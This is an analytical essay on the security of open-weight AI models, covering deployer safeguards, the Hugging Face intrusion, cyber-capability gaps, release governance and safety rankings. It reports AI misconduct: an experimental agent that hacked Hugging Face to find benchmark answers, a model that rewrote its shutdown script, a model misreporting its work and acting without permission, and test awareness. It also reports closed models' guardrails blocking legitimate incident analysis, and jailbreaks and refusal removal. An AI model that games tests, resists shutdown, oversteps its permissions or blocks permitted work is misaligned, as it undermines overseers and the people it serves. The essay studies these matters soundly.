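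European and Californian rules require large developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities, like the developers, do not know who runs an open-weight model. Ordinary software has public databases of known flaws and tools that compare them with what an organisation has installed. A similar system for open-weight models would help organisations find out about flaws in the models they run. The signed lists of files that Nvidia publishes could identify official versions, but derivatives would be harder to match because their weights are different.

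Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. Software companies often ask researchers to keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, and most users then install the repair within weeks or months. Many users of an open-weight model will never update their copies, so a detailed warning remains useful to attackers for as long as people run the old version. But if the developer keeps the details to itself, the hospital cannot test whether its own system has the problem. A reasonable compromise might be to announce quickly which versions are affected and how to protect them, and to give the details only to deployers and hosts who ask and can show who they are.

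A new version of a model may lack earlier fixes. For example, an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Deployers therefore have to keep their old tests accessible and repeat them on each new model.

#### What the hospital can do by itself

The hospital can act before April. It can have its guard model reject letters with the suspicious formatting, or limit the model to one patient's record at a time. It could also pay for extra post-training, which may need little computing if somebody else has already written suitable tests.

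The hospital should also be able to switch the model off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, included an "emergency brake" among seven rules for running AI inside companies, along with the advice to "trust the model the least" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). The brake works only if the hospital can manage without the model. If it has dismissed the typists who used to write the letters, its managers may be very reluctant to switch the model off.

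### Whether deployers can do the work

Deployers have a good case for taking on much of this work. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that safety depends on permissions, guardrails, logs and the rest of an agent's system, and not only on whether its weights are open. Tarre (2026), in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, reports that many security specialists now see the main weaknesses in how organisations deploy and control AI. The hospital example partly supports this view, since only the hospital knows which records a letter-writing assistant needs and when a doctor has to ask about overdoses.

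But deployers do not always put safeguards in place. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (November 2026), Maor warned that many organisations adopt open-weight models for their lower cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. A company that switches to such a model to save money may be especially unwilling to spend the savings on testing it.

A developer that expects deployers to add safety may build less of it into the model. Cisco compared how well open-weight models resisted jailbreaks attempted in a single message and over several messages. The gap in resistance was largest for models whose developers had concentrated on ability, such as Meta's Llama, and smaller for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Cisco notes that Meta had described developers who build on its models as "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", but infers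 only that the developers' priorities may explain the difference. If that is right, a hospital that installed Llama with its default settings would have got the weaker protection without choosing it.

Some safety work is the same for every deployer, so repeating it is wasteful. If 1,000 hospitals each ran Scale's training against unlawful profiling, they would spend $186,000 on computing and need 1,000 teams able to do it. Nvidia could do the training once, for $186, and publish the result in the next Nemotron. The developer should handle behaviour that hardly any deployer wants, such as unlawful profiling and wasted tokens, and leave decisions that depend on local facts to the people who know them. Over-refusal is harder to settle centrally because deployers disagree about how cautious a model should be, but a developer can publish a stricter and a looser version.

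Microsoft and Nvidia have commercial reasons to help companies feel comfortable with open-weight models, since Microsoft rents out the computers that run them and Nvidia makes the chips. Their guidance can still be right, and a hospital is better off with free tests than with none. But the hospital also needs an employee who can run the tests, interpret the scores and tell its managers if the model is not ready. An organisation without such a person would usually do better to rent an open-weight model from a host that filters and updates it, even if that means giving up some privacy.

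## Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

Many companies that supply deployers with open-weight models and tools also argue that publishing weights makes computer systems more secure. Microsoft organised an open letter on the subject, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories warn that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because these models "can be breached, misused, or fail".

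Supporters of open weights usually argue that publishing the weights of capable models improves security because more people can inspect an open model than a closed one, defenders need models they can run and adapt on their own machines, and dependence on a few closed providers is itself a danger. There is some evidence for each of these reasons, but all of it concerns what defenders gain, and whether publication improves security also depends on what attackers gain.

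### Inspecting an open model

Supporters often compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. According to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, open source earned its place in the economy because people could inspect it, rather than because it was free.

The comparison with open-source software is limited because nobody can find a flaw by reading through 816 billion weights, the way a programmer can notice a missing check by reading the code of an image program. Outsiders have to experiment on the model instead, and they can do some of that through a closed service.

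Access to the weights allows better experiments. Thinking Machines credits open weights with much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whom the company cites, found that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's activations. Removing that pattern mostly stops the model from refusing. Developers learned from this not to rely on refusals, but they can apply the lesson only to their next model, while attackers can easily remove refusals from every model already published.

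A developer could also let vetted researchers examine the weights without publishing them, as Thinking Machines suggests for the stages before a full release. That would preserve much of the benefit, but the developer would decide who could scrutinise its model. Foerster, the Cambridge computer scientist, told Hall that some closed providers offer special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

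### Running models on one's own machines

Open weights let a security team train a model for its own work and run it without sending another company its logs, which can contain passwords and customers' data. The security company CrowdStrike is fine-tuning Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model to write the queries that analysts use to search logs. The model reached 96 per cent accuracy in internal tests, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Both companies stand to gain from a good result, but the task is narrow enough that a small, specially trained model could plausibly do it well.

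The best-known evidence that defenders need such models comes from Hugging Face, whose staff had to investigate a break-in during July 2026.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder, an AI agent, began by uploading a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and two flaws in the software that does this let the dataset run code on one of the company's machines. The agent took control of the machine, collected credentials for other systems, and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of actions through a large number of short-lived sandboxes.

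Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system eventually connected the signs of the attack, though it could have done so sooner. The company later acknowledged, in a report summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that the alerts had too low a priority, so nobody understood the whole attack while it was happening.

The staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first gave it to closed American models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The later report identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, whose guardrails did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and using one.

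So Hugging Face's staff installed a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, compressed by Nvidia, on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, decode the malicious code, list the credentials the intruder had accessed and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials or the attacker's data outside the company's systems.

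Hugging Face fixed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets, and the company was still checking whether the intruder had also accessed customers' data. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

When Hugging Face first reported the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the attacker was an experimental OpenAI agent searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the later report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

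#### What one incident can prove

The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can stop legitimate work in an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to do the work instead. One case doesn't show how often this happens. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told another Fortune (2026) reporter that open models let the staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

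The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that open weights are necessary, because closed providers could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers and wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. But approval would not solve the privacy problem, and a company that had not applied before an attack might have to wait for approval during one.

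Some supporters also credit GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face does. Nvidia writes that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the attack "and contain the intrusion". In Hugging Face's account, staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log but contained the attack themselves by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The list of stolen credentials presumably helped them do this.

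Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, since few companies know more about running open-weight models. Running a model the size of Thinking Machines' Inkling at full precision would cost about $1,150 a day at $3 per chip-hour. Many medium-sized companies could pay that for a week, but they would find it harder to set up an unfamiliar model while an intruder was in their network. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and test a model beforehand.

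The incident doesn't settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, because it involves only defensive use. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it didn't refuse to work with malicious code, but in CAISI's tests it complied just as readily with requests to build exploits. A full comparison would have to count the attacks that such models make easier as well as the investigations they speed up.

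### Dependence on a few providers

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. It did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports. Fable 5 had been public for three days.

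A bank in Frankfurt that started using Fable 5 to check its software on the Wednesday would have lost access to the model on the Friday. The order would not have stopped a downloaded copy of an open-weight model from working. UK AISI counts this as one of the benefits of open weights, since a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that customers already hold.

The bank could have switched to another closed provider, and the interruption was temporary, since Hugging Face was able to try Fable in July. Users of open weights also depend on developers for new versions, but losing updates is usually less urgent than losing the model, and a bank can prepare for it.

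The objection that open models can also create a shared weakness is harder to answer. A jailbreak that works on Alibaba's Qwen may well work on many of the models derived from it. Nvidia praises open defence for having "no single point of failure", but defenders achieve this by using different models, whether open or closed.

The danger of dependence is a good reason for the world to have some capable open-weight models, but a weaker reason to publish any particular one. If a company already keeps a copy of GLM-5.2 for emergencies, the next release only improves its backup.

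### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Many of the companies that make these arguments belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. It had 37 members at the start, according to Defense One (2026), and more than 120 by 4 August. Members include security companies such as CrowdStrike, corporate AI users such as Visa and DoorDash, and developers of open-weight models such as Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines. On 2 September Nvidia handed the Alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, according to The Stack.

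The Alliance aims to build and share open tools that protect software and AI agents. Most contributions concern the systems around a model.

| Member | Contribution | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | Work on SPIFFE/SPIRE | Verifying the identity of agents and services |
| Amazon | Cedar | Setting limits on what an agent may do |
| Microsoft | MDASH | Using several agents to find flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them |
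| Cisco | Two small Antares models | Locating known kinds of flaws in a company's code |
| Mistral | Shieldstral | Screening content in several media |
| Uber | Parts of its ADR system | Reconstructing what an agent did and detecting threats |

Some of these tools are heavily used, such as Uber's system, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But members built them separately, and some are years older than the Alliance, so it is hard to know how much the Alliance has added beyond publicity and a common list. The tools also do not all support the case for publishing weights, since Amazon's Cedar can restrict an agent that runs on a closed model just as well.

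The main joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a proposed system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would tell those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and stresses learning over blame or enforcement. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would still have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. The rules would apply to both open and closed systems. If SAFE had existed in July, Hugging Face could have used it to warn other companies that safeguards might block their investigations. In September SAFE was still a draft open for comment.

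The Alliance does not appear to set any condition for releasing a model. In the founding statement, Nvidia writes that openness should go together with "strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation". But neither the statement nor the Alliance's website contains a limit on dangerous abilities, a test that members must run before publishing weights, or a penalty for publishing a dangerous model. A group formed to share tools may not need such rules, but without them, a developer's membership does not give deployers evidence that its models are safe.

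Nvidia also used the launch to ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". As a chipmaker, it would benefit if governments agreed.

### What attackers gain

Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, while Google and OpenAI signed after initially holding back. Capital Brief reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against companies that copy models by training on their outputs.

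Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open models. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers the concerns about cyberattacks credible, though it expects restrictions to favour large AI companies and to do little against sophisticated attackers.

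Critics argue that attackers get the same model as defenders and can use it more freely. A criminal can remove the model's refusals and doesn't need a manager's permission to act. A hospital has to get repairs approved, test them and avoid interrupting surgery. It also has to fix every serious flaw in its network, while an intruder may need only one. Defenders have some advantages too. A software company can search its own code, including code outsiders never see, and repair flaws before it sells the program. This works best if the company gets a capable model before criminals do.

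#### How far open-weight models trail in cyber ability

UK AISI tried to measure how much time defenders have. In July 2026, it estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were meant for people with some technical background, and only eight were meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a gap of four months.

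The second test was a complete attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The institute trusts this result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

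The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well might still fail against a well-defended company. The comparison between open and closed models is more reliable, because both faced the same easy conditions.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would buy an attacker 11 attempts with Opus 4.5 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly weaker on this test, and hundreds of attempts do not help if a model can never get past a certain step. But a criminal who does not care which company they hack could try V4-Pro on hundreds of badly protected ones.

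UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April. Later tests suggest open-weight models are catching up. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models by a wide margin at developing exploits. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Mythos 5 existed by 12 June and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, so the gap on that test was at least four months.

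#### What defenders can do in four months

Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in remote-access software that 1,000 hospitals use. The manufacturer releases a patch a month later, and in each month after that, half of the hospitals that are still unpatched install it. The table shows how many hospitals are still exposed when an open-weight model that can find the same flaw is released.

| Time between the closed and the open-weight model | Hospitals still exposed |
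|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 4 months | 125 |
| 7 months | 16 |
| 10 months | 2 |

In this example, a four-month delay protects most of the hospitals but leaves about eight times as many exposed as a seven-month delay. Narrowing the gap by even a few months can therefore make a large difference.

Real hospitals would probably do worse. Some use scanners whose manufacturers no longer issue software fixes, and a delay helps those hospitals only if they replace or disconnect the scanners. Fixes can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The delay is also useful only if someone with access to the closed model examines the hospital's software.

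In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to find, fix and disclose flaws in important open-source software. Its members share a response team and a disclosure procedure. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Nvidia and Microsoft, so companies that disagree about publishing weights can still work together to fix flaws.

#### Documented misuse

Criminals and spies have used both open-weight and closed models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands for collecting information from infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. Four months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's closed Claude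 Code tool against about thirty organisations.

Such cases are weak evidence of which kind of model attackers prefer. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign in detail because the group used its service. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have seen their requests. Victims may not be able to tell which kind of model was used either. When Hugging Face published its first account, its staff had analysed thousands of the intruder's actions and still did not know whether the model involved was a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one. Misuse of open weights is therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

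Some supporters reply that restricting American developers would not help much. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that malicious people elsewhere would probably get similar abilities from models that are already freely available. If so, closed models alone cannot protect hospitals, which will need to repair their software whatever American companies decide. A delay would still give hospitals more time for those repairs.

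### Why biology may be different

UK AISI's estimate applies only to cyber ability. The argument that defenders benefit from the same abilities is strongest in this area, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and the vendor can then send the fix to every customer at almost no cost.

A model that explains how to make a virus more contagious does not also give defenders a vaccine. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines were approved in 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and most people in the world waited longer for a dose. A biological attack could also kill far more people than a typical cyberattack.

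Attackers face more obstacles in biology too. A hacker with a downloaded model can make hundreds of attempts in a day, while someone growing a virus needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and may lose weeks to a failed experiment. A model's advice removes only some of these obstacles. The rest make an attack less likely, but the public would still have no quick remedy if one succeeded.

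Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how many defenders need the dangerous knowledge. Almost every organisation with a computer network has security flaws to find, so limiting a model's cyber capabilities to a few approved users leaves many defenders without help. Far fewer people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer could give vaccine researchers monitored access without publishing the weights. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and looking for new viruses in waste water, do not require a public model with this knowledge.

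Dangerous biological knowledge may also be easier to filter out of training data than hacking skill. Thinking Machines suggests that much of it consists of specific laboratory findings that a model learns from specific documents, though the company calls this an open question.

A developer could therefore reasonably give defenders several months to use a model that is good at finding software flaws before publishing it, and still withhold a model that gives comparable help with biological weapons.

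## Whether the safety teams can restrain releases

A company that withholds or delays a model loses sales, users or publicity, so somebody inside it has to insist on holding the model back. Critics doubt that safety staff at open-weight developers can do this. They argue that the companies profit from spreading their models, that the staff report to the people who want the release, and that outsiders see too little of the safety work to judge it.

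### What companies gain by publishing weights

The Next Web argued in August 2026 that Nvidia's new safety team has a business purpose. Companies will not let an agent act on sensitive data until they trust it, and every new user of AI needs chips. Open weights suit Nvidia particularly well because a hospital that installs its own model will probably buy Nvidia's chips, while one that rents a closed model may be using chips designed by Google or Amazon.

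Other developers release weights for different reasons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, the Llama models gave Meta influence over outside developers even while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights in August partly to regain momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic and to win political support. Moonshot lacks the chips to serve everyone who might want its models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run Kimi on their own machines, which spreads Moonshot's influence while it continues to sell subscriptions.

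Closed developers also have a profit motive, and a more direct one, since they charge for use of their models. The motive alone is therefore not enough to conclude that open-weight developers are less careful, but it does affect which safety work gets done. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files or obey instructions hidden in an email. The bank gains very little if the same model also resists a stranger who downloads it and trains it to help with a biological weapon, because that resistance mostly protects other people. Nvidia's new team fits this pattern, since the team's software repairs benefit both Nvidia and its customers.

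There is some evidence that business customers make developers more open about their work. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. On questions about how they build their models, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. IBM, which sells to businesses, scored 95 out of 100 overall, the highest score in the index's three editions. However, four companies are a small sample, and the score of Mistral, which also has many business customers, fell 37 points in a year.

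### Who can refuse a release

Few developers have given anyone outside senior management written authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts review nine companies for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. The reviewers criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

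DeepSeek has since gone further, at least in its stated policy. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its risk policy and disclosed that it had set up an ethics committee, which must approve the release of its stronger open-weight models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts.

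DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the best open-weight model | A satisfactory safety assessment |
| L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and the committee's approval |
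| L3: as strong as the leading closed models, or stronger | The committee's approval and a documented margin of safety |

At every level, DeepSeek promises not to go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also requires separate approval for its online service and the public weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Like other rules based on marginal risk, the policy has the weakness that another company's release can remove the need for approval. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is slightly better at hacking than any existing open-weight model. It is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model the next day, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs that approval, though it is as dangerous as before.

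The committee is also not independent of the people who want to release the model, because managers and product staff sit on it. The safety members' power depends on the voting rules and on whether the chief executive can overrule the result, and the press reports make neither clear. 刘 doubts more generally whether companies will follow voluntary safety rules that conflict with their commercial interests.

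Staff who lose an internal argument can still warn the public, but a company can punish them for it. Although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Meta's parting with the Virtue AI staff in October is harder to interpret.

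Companies can reasonably reply that somebody has to weigh the danger of a release against its benefits, and that executives can order more training or pay for a delay, which safety researchers usually can't. Documented cases partly show whether executives listen to those researchers.

### Releases that safety concerns delayed or changed

In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to release its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, chief executive Sam Altman announced a delay. He said the company needed more time to test the model and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

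The delay shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to miss a release date to run safety tests. The tests may not have changed anything, since OpenAI does not appear to have said that it altered the model in response.

The table compares this with four other cases from 2026. It leaves out Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed for six months.

| Model | The concern | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
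| OpenAI's gpt-oss (July 2025) | OpenAI wanted more tests | Postponed the release by about three weeks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Government testers found no safeguards against use in cyberattacks | Published the weights on the planned date |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Z.ai found the model very good at hacking | Held back the weights for two weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model (September 2026) | OpenAI's tests found deception and unauthorised actions | Dropped the release |
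| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot did not want to advance the frontier of hacking ability | Removed hacking material from the training data |

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a company going ahead with a release. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the British and American governments published their joint results four days before the weights were due. Forkast, the small news site that carried Park's article, later reported that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned.

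Moonshot may have had a defensible reason to release Kimi K3, since it could have judged the added danger tolerable. The model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for the previous open-weight leader and roughly 76 per cent for the best closed American models. It failed all 41 tasks that required it to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models succeeded in 20. But Moonshot could also have added refusal training before the release, which might have taken only a few weeks.

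OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned went further than any of the open-weight cases. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to continue with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The Associated Press calls the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), but Zeff reports that OpenAI will concentrate on later models instead.

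As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's safety staff had no formal veto, but their findings still stopped a major product. This is good evidence that safety staff can have influence without a veto. But customers also dislike a model that lies about its work and oversteps its instructions, so the safety and commercial reasons for stopping it largely overlapped. A developer of open weights faces a harder choice when a model works well for every paying customer but would also help criminals.

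No developer appears to have permanently cancelled an open-weight release because of a safety finding. The public record is incomplete, however, because a company can drop an unannounced model or ignore an internal warning without outsiders finding out. Safety staff may therefore have more or less influence than the record suggests.

### How rankings score open-weight developers

#### The AI Safety Index

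The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These included whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, whether it has a safety framework, how its models do on safety benchmarks, and how it protects whistleblowers. The table gives the overall score, out of 4.3, and the grades in three of the areas.

| Company | Model assessed | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
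|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open-weight | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.33 | F | F | F |

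The four companies assessed on open-weight models averaged 0.64, and the other five averaged 1.78. Meta counts as closed here because Muse Spark was still closed on 3 June, when the institute finished collecting evidence.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One indicator does count against open models, because it measures whether developers stop fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, but it is one of nine indicators in one of six areas. If the reviewers weighted everything equally, dropping from the best possible mark to zero on this indicator would lower a company's overall score by 0.08 points. The reviewers chose their own weightings, so the effect may have been larger, but it could hardly explain a gap of more than one point. Releasing open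 weights also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

Missing information probably explains more of the gap. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a survey. Five answered, and Z.ai was the only one of them assessed on an open-weight model. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, so an F may sometimes reflect a lack of information. In current harms, where grades rely heavily on outside tests of the models, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D-.

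The index also partly reflects its publisher's views. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it supported a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Axios notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. These are good reasons to give little weight to small differences, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba.

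Z.ai's survey answers also show that safety measures designed for a service can sound more reassuring than they are. Z.ai reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but that can only be true of copies it controls. It also reported that its "Safety Center" has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

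#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's ranking gives a different result. In December 2025, Stanford scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the five that publish weights did better on average than the eight that do not, both overall and in every main area. But IBM's score of 95 accounts for much of this lead. If IBM had scored 41, the average for all 13 companies, the average for the five open-weight developers would have been about 11 points lower. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta was also in the bottom half.

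Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell by 14. Part of the general decline may come from changes to the test, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced new indicators and made some existing ones stricter.

The two rankings measure different things. A company can get points in Stanford's index for disclosing its training data or its environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that ten of the companies disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. Such disclosures are useful, but they have little to do with whether a safety team can delay a release.

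### The Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their promises included publishing a safety framework by early 2025 and not releasing models above the framework's risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the companies had published by around that deadline. Twelve of the twenty, including Meta and Nvidia, had published a framework. Six had not: Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

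Most of the six publish open weights, so open-weight developers have a worse record on this promise than closed ones, though Meta and Nvidia kept it. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Z.ai employees helped Tse and colleagues write a framework, but it is a proposal for developers in general, and Z.ai does not appear to have adopted it. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but it has now published the kind of rules that Mistral promised and did not deliver.

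The promise not to release a model above the threshold is harder to check, because a company can keep it by raising the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Three of these four mainly keep their best models closed, so the problem is not limited to companies that release open weights.

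### What outsiders can check once the weights are public

Supporters of open weights reasonably answer the complaint about disclosure by noting that once a company publishes its model, outsiders can test its claims without its permission. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. Anyone with enough chips can fine-tune the model and see how dangerous it becomes. Testers can also be sure they have the same model people are using, because the company cannot quietly change it.

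Outsiders can test closed models too, but in fewer ways. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When outsiders test published weights, their findings come too late to change the copies already in circulation, but can still embarrass the developer into doing better on its next release.

Outside testers who work before the release can do more, provided they or the company publish unwelcome results. Meta reported that Apollo Research had found the original Muse Spark to be aware of being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta's own staff then found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the launch decision. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek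 commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. According to ChinaTechNews, in one test the model tried 40 per cent of the time to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12 per cent when DeepSeek's filters were on.

The higher figure is more relevant to people who download the weights. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek's new policy takes account of this by requiring staff to test models intended for open release without the filters on its service. This test is less demanding than a worst-case fine-tuning test, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training.

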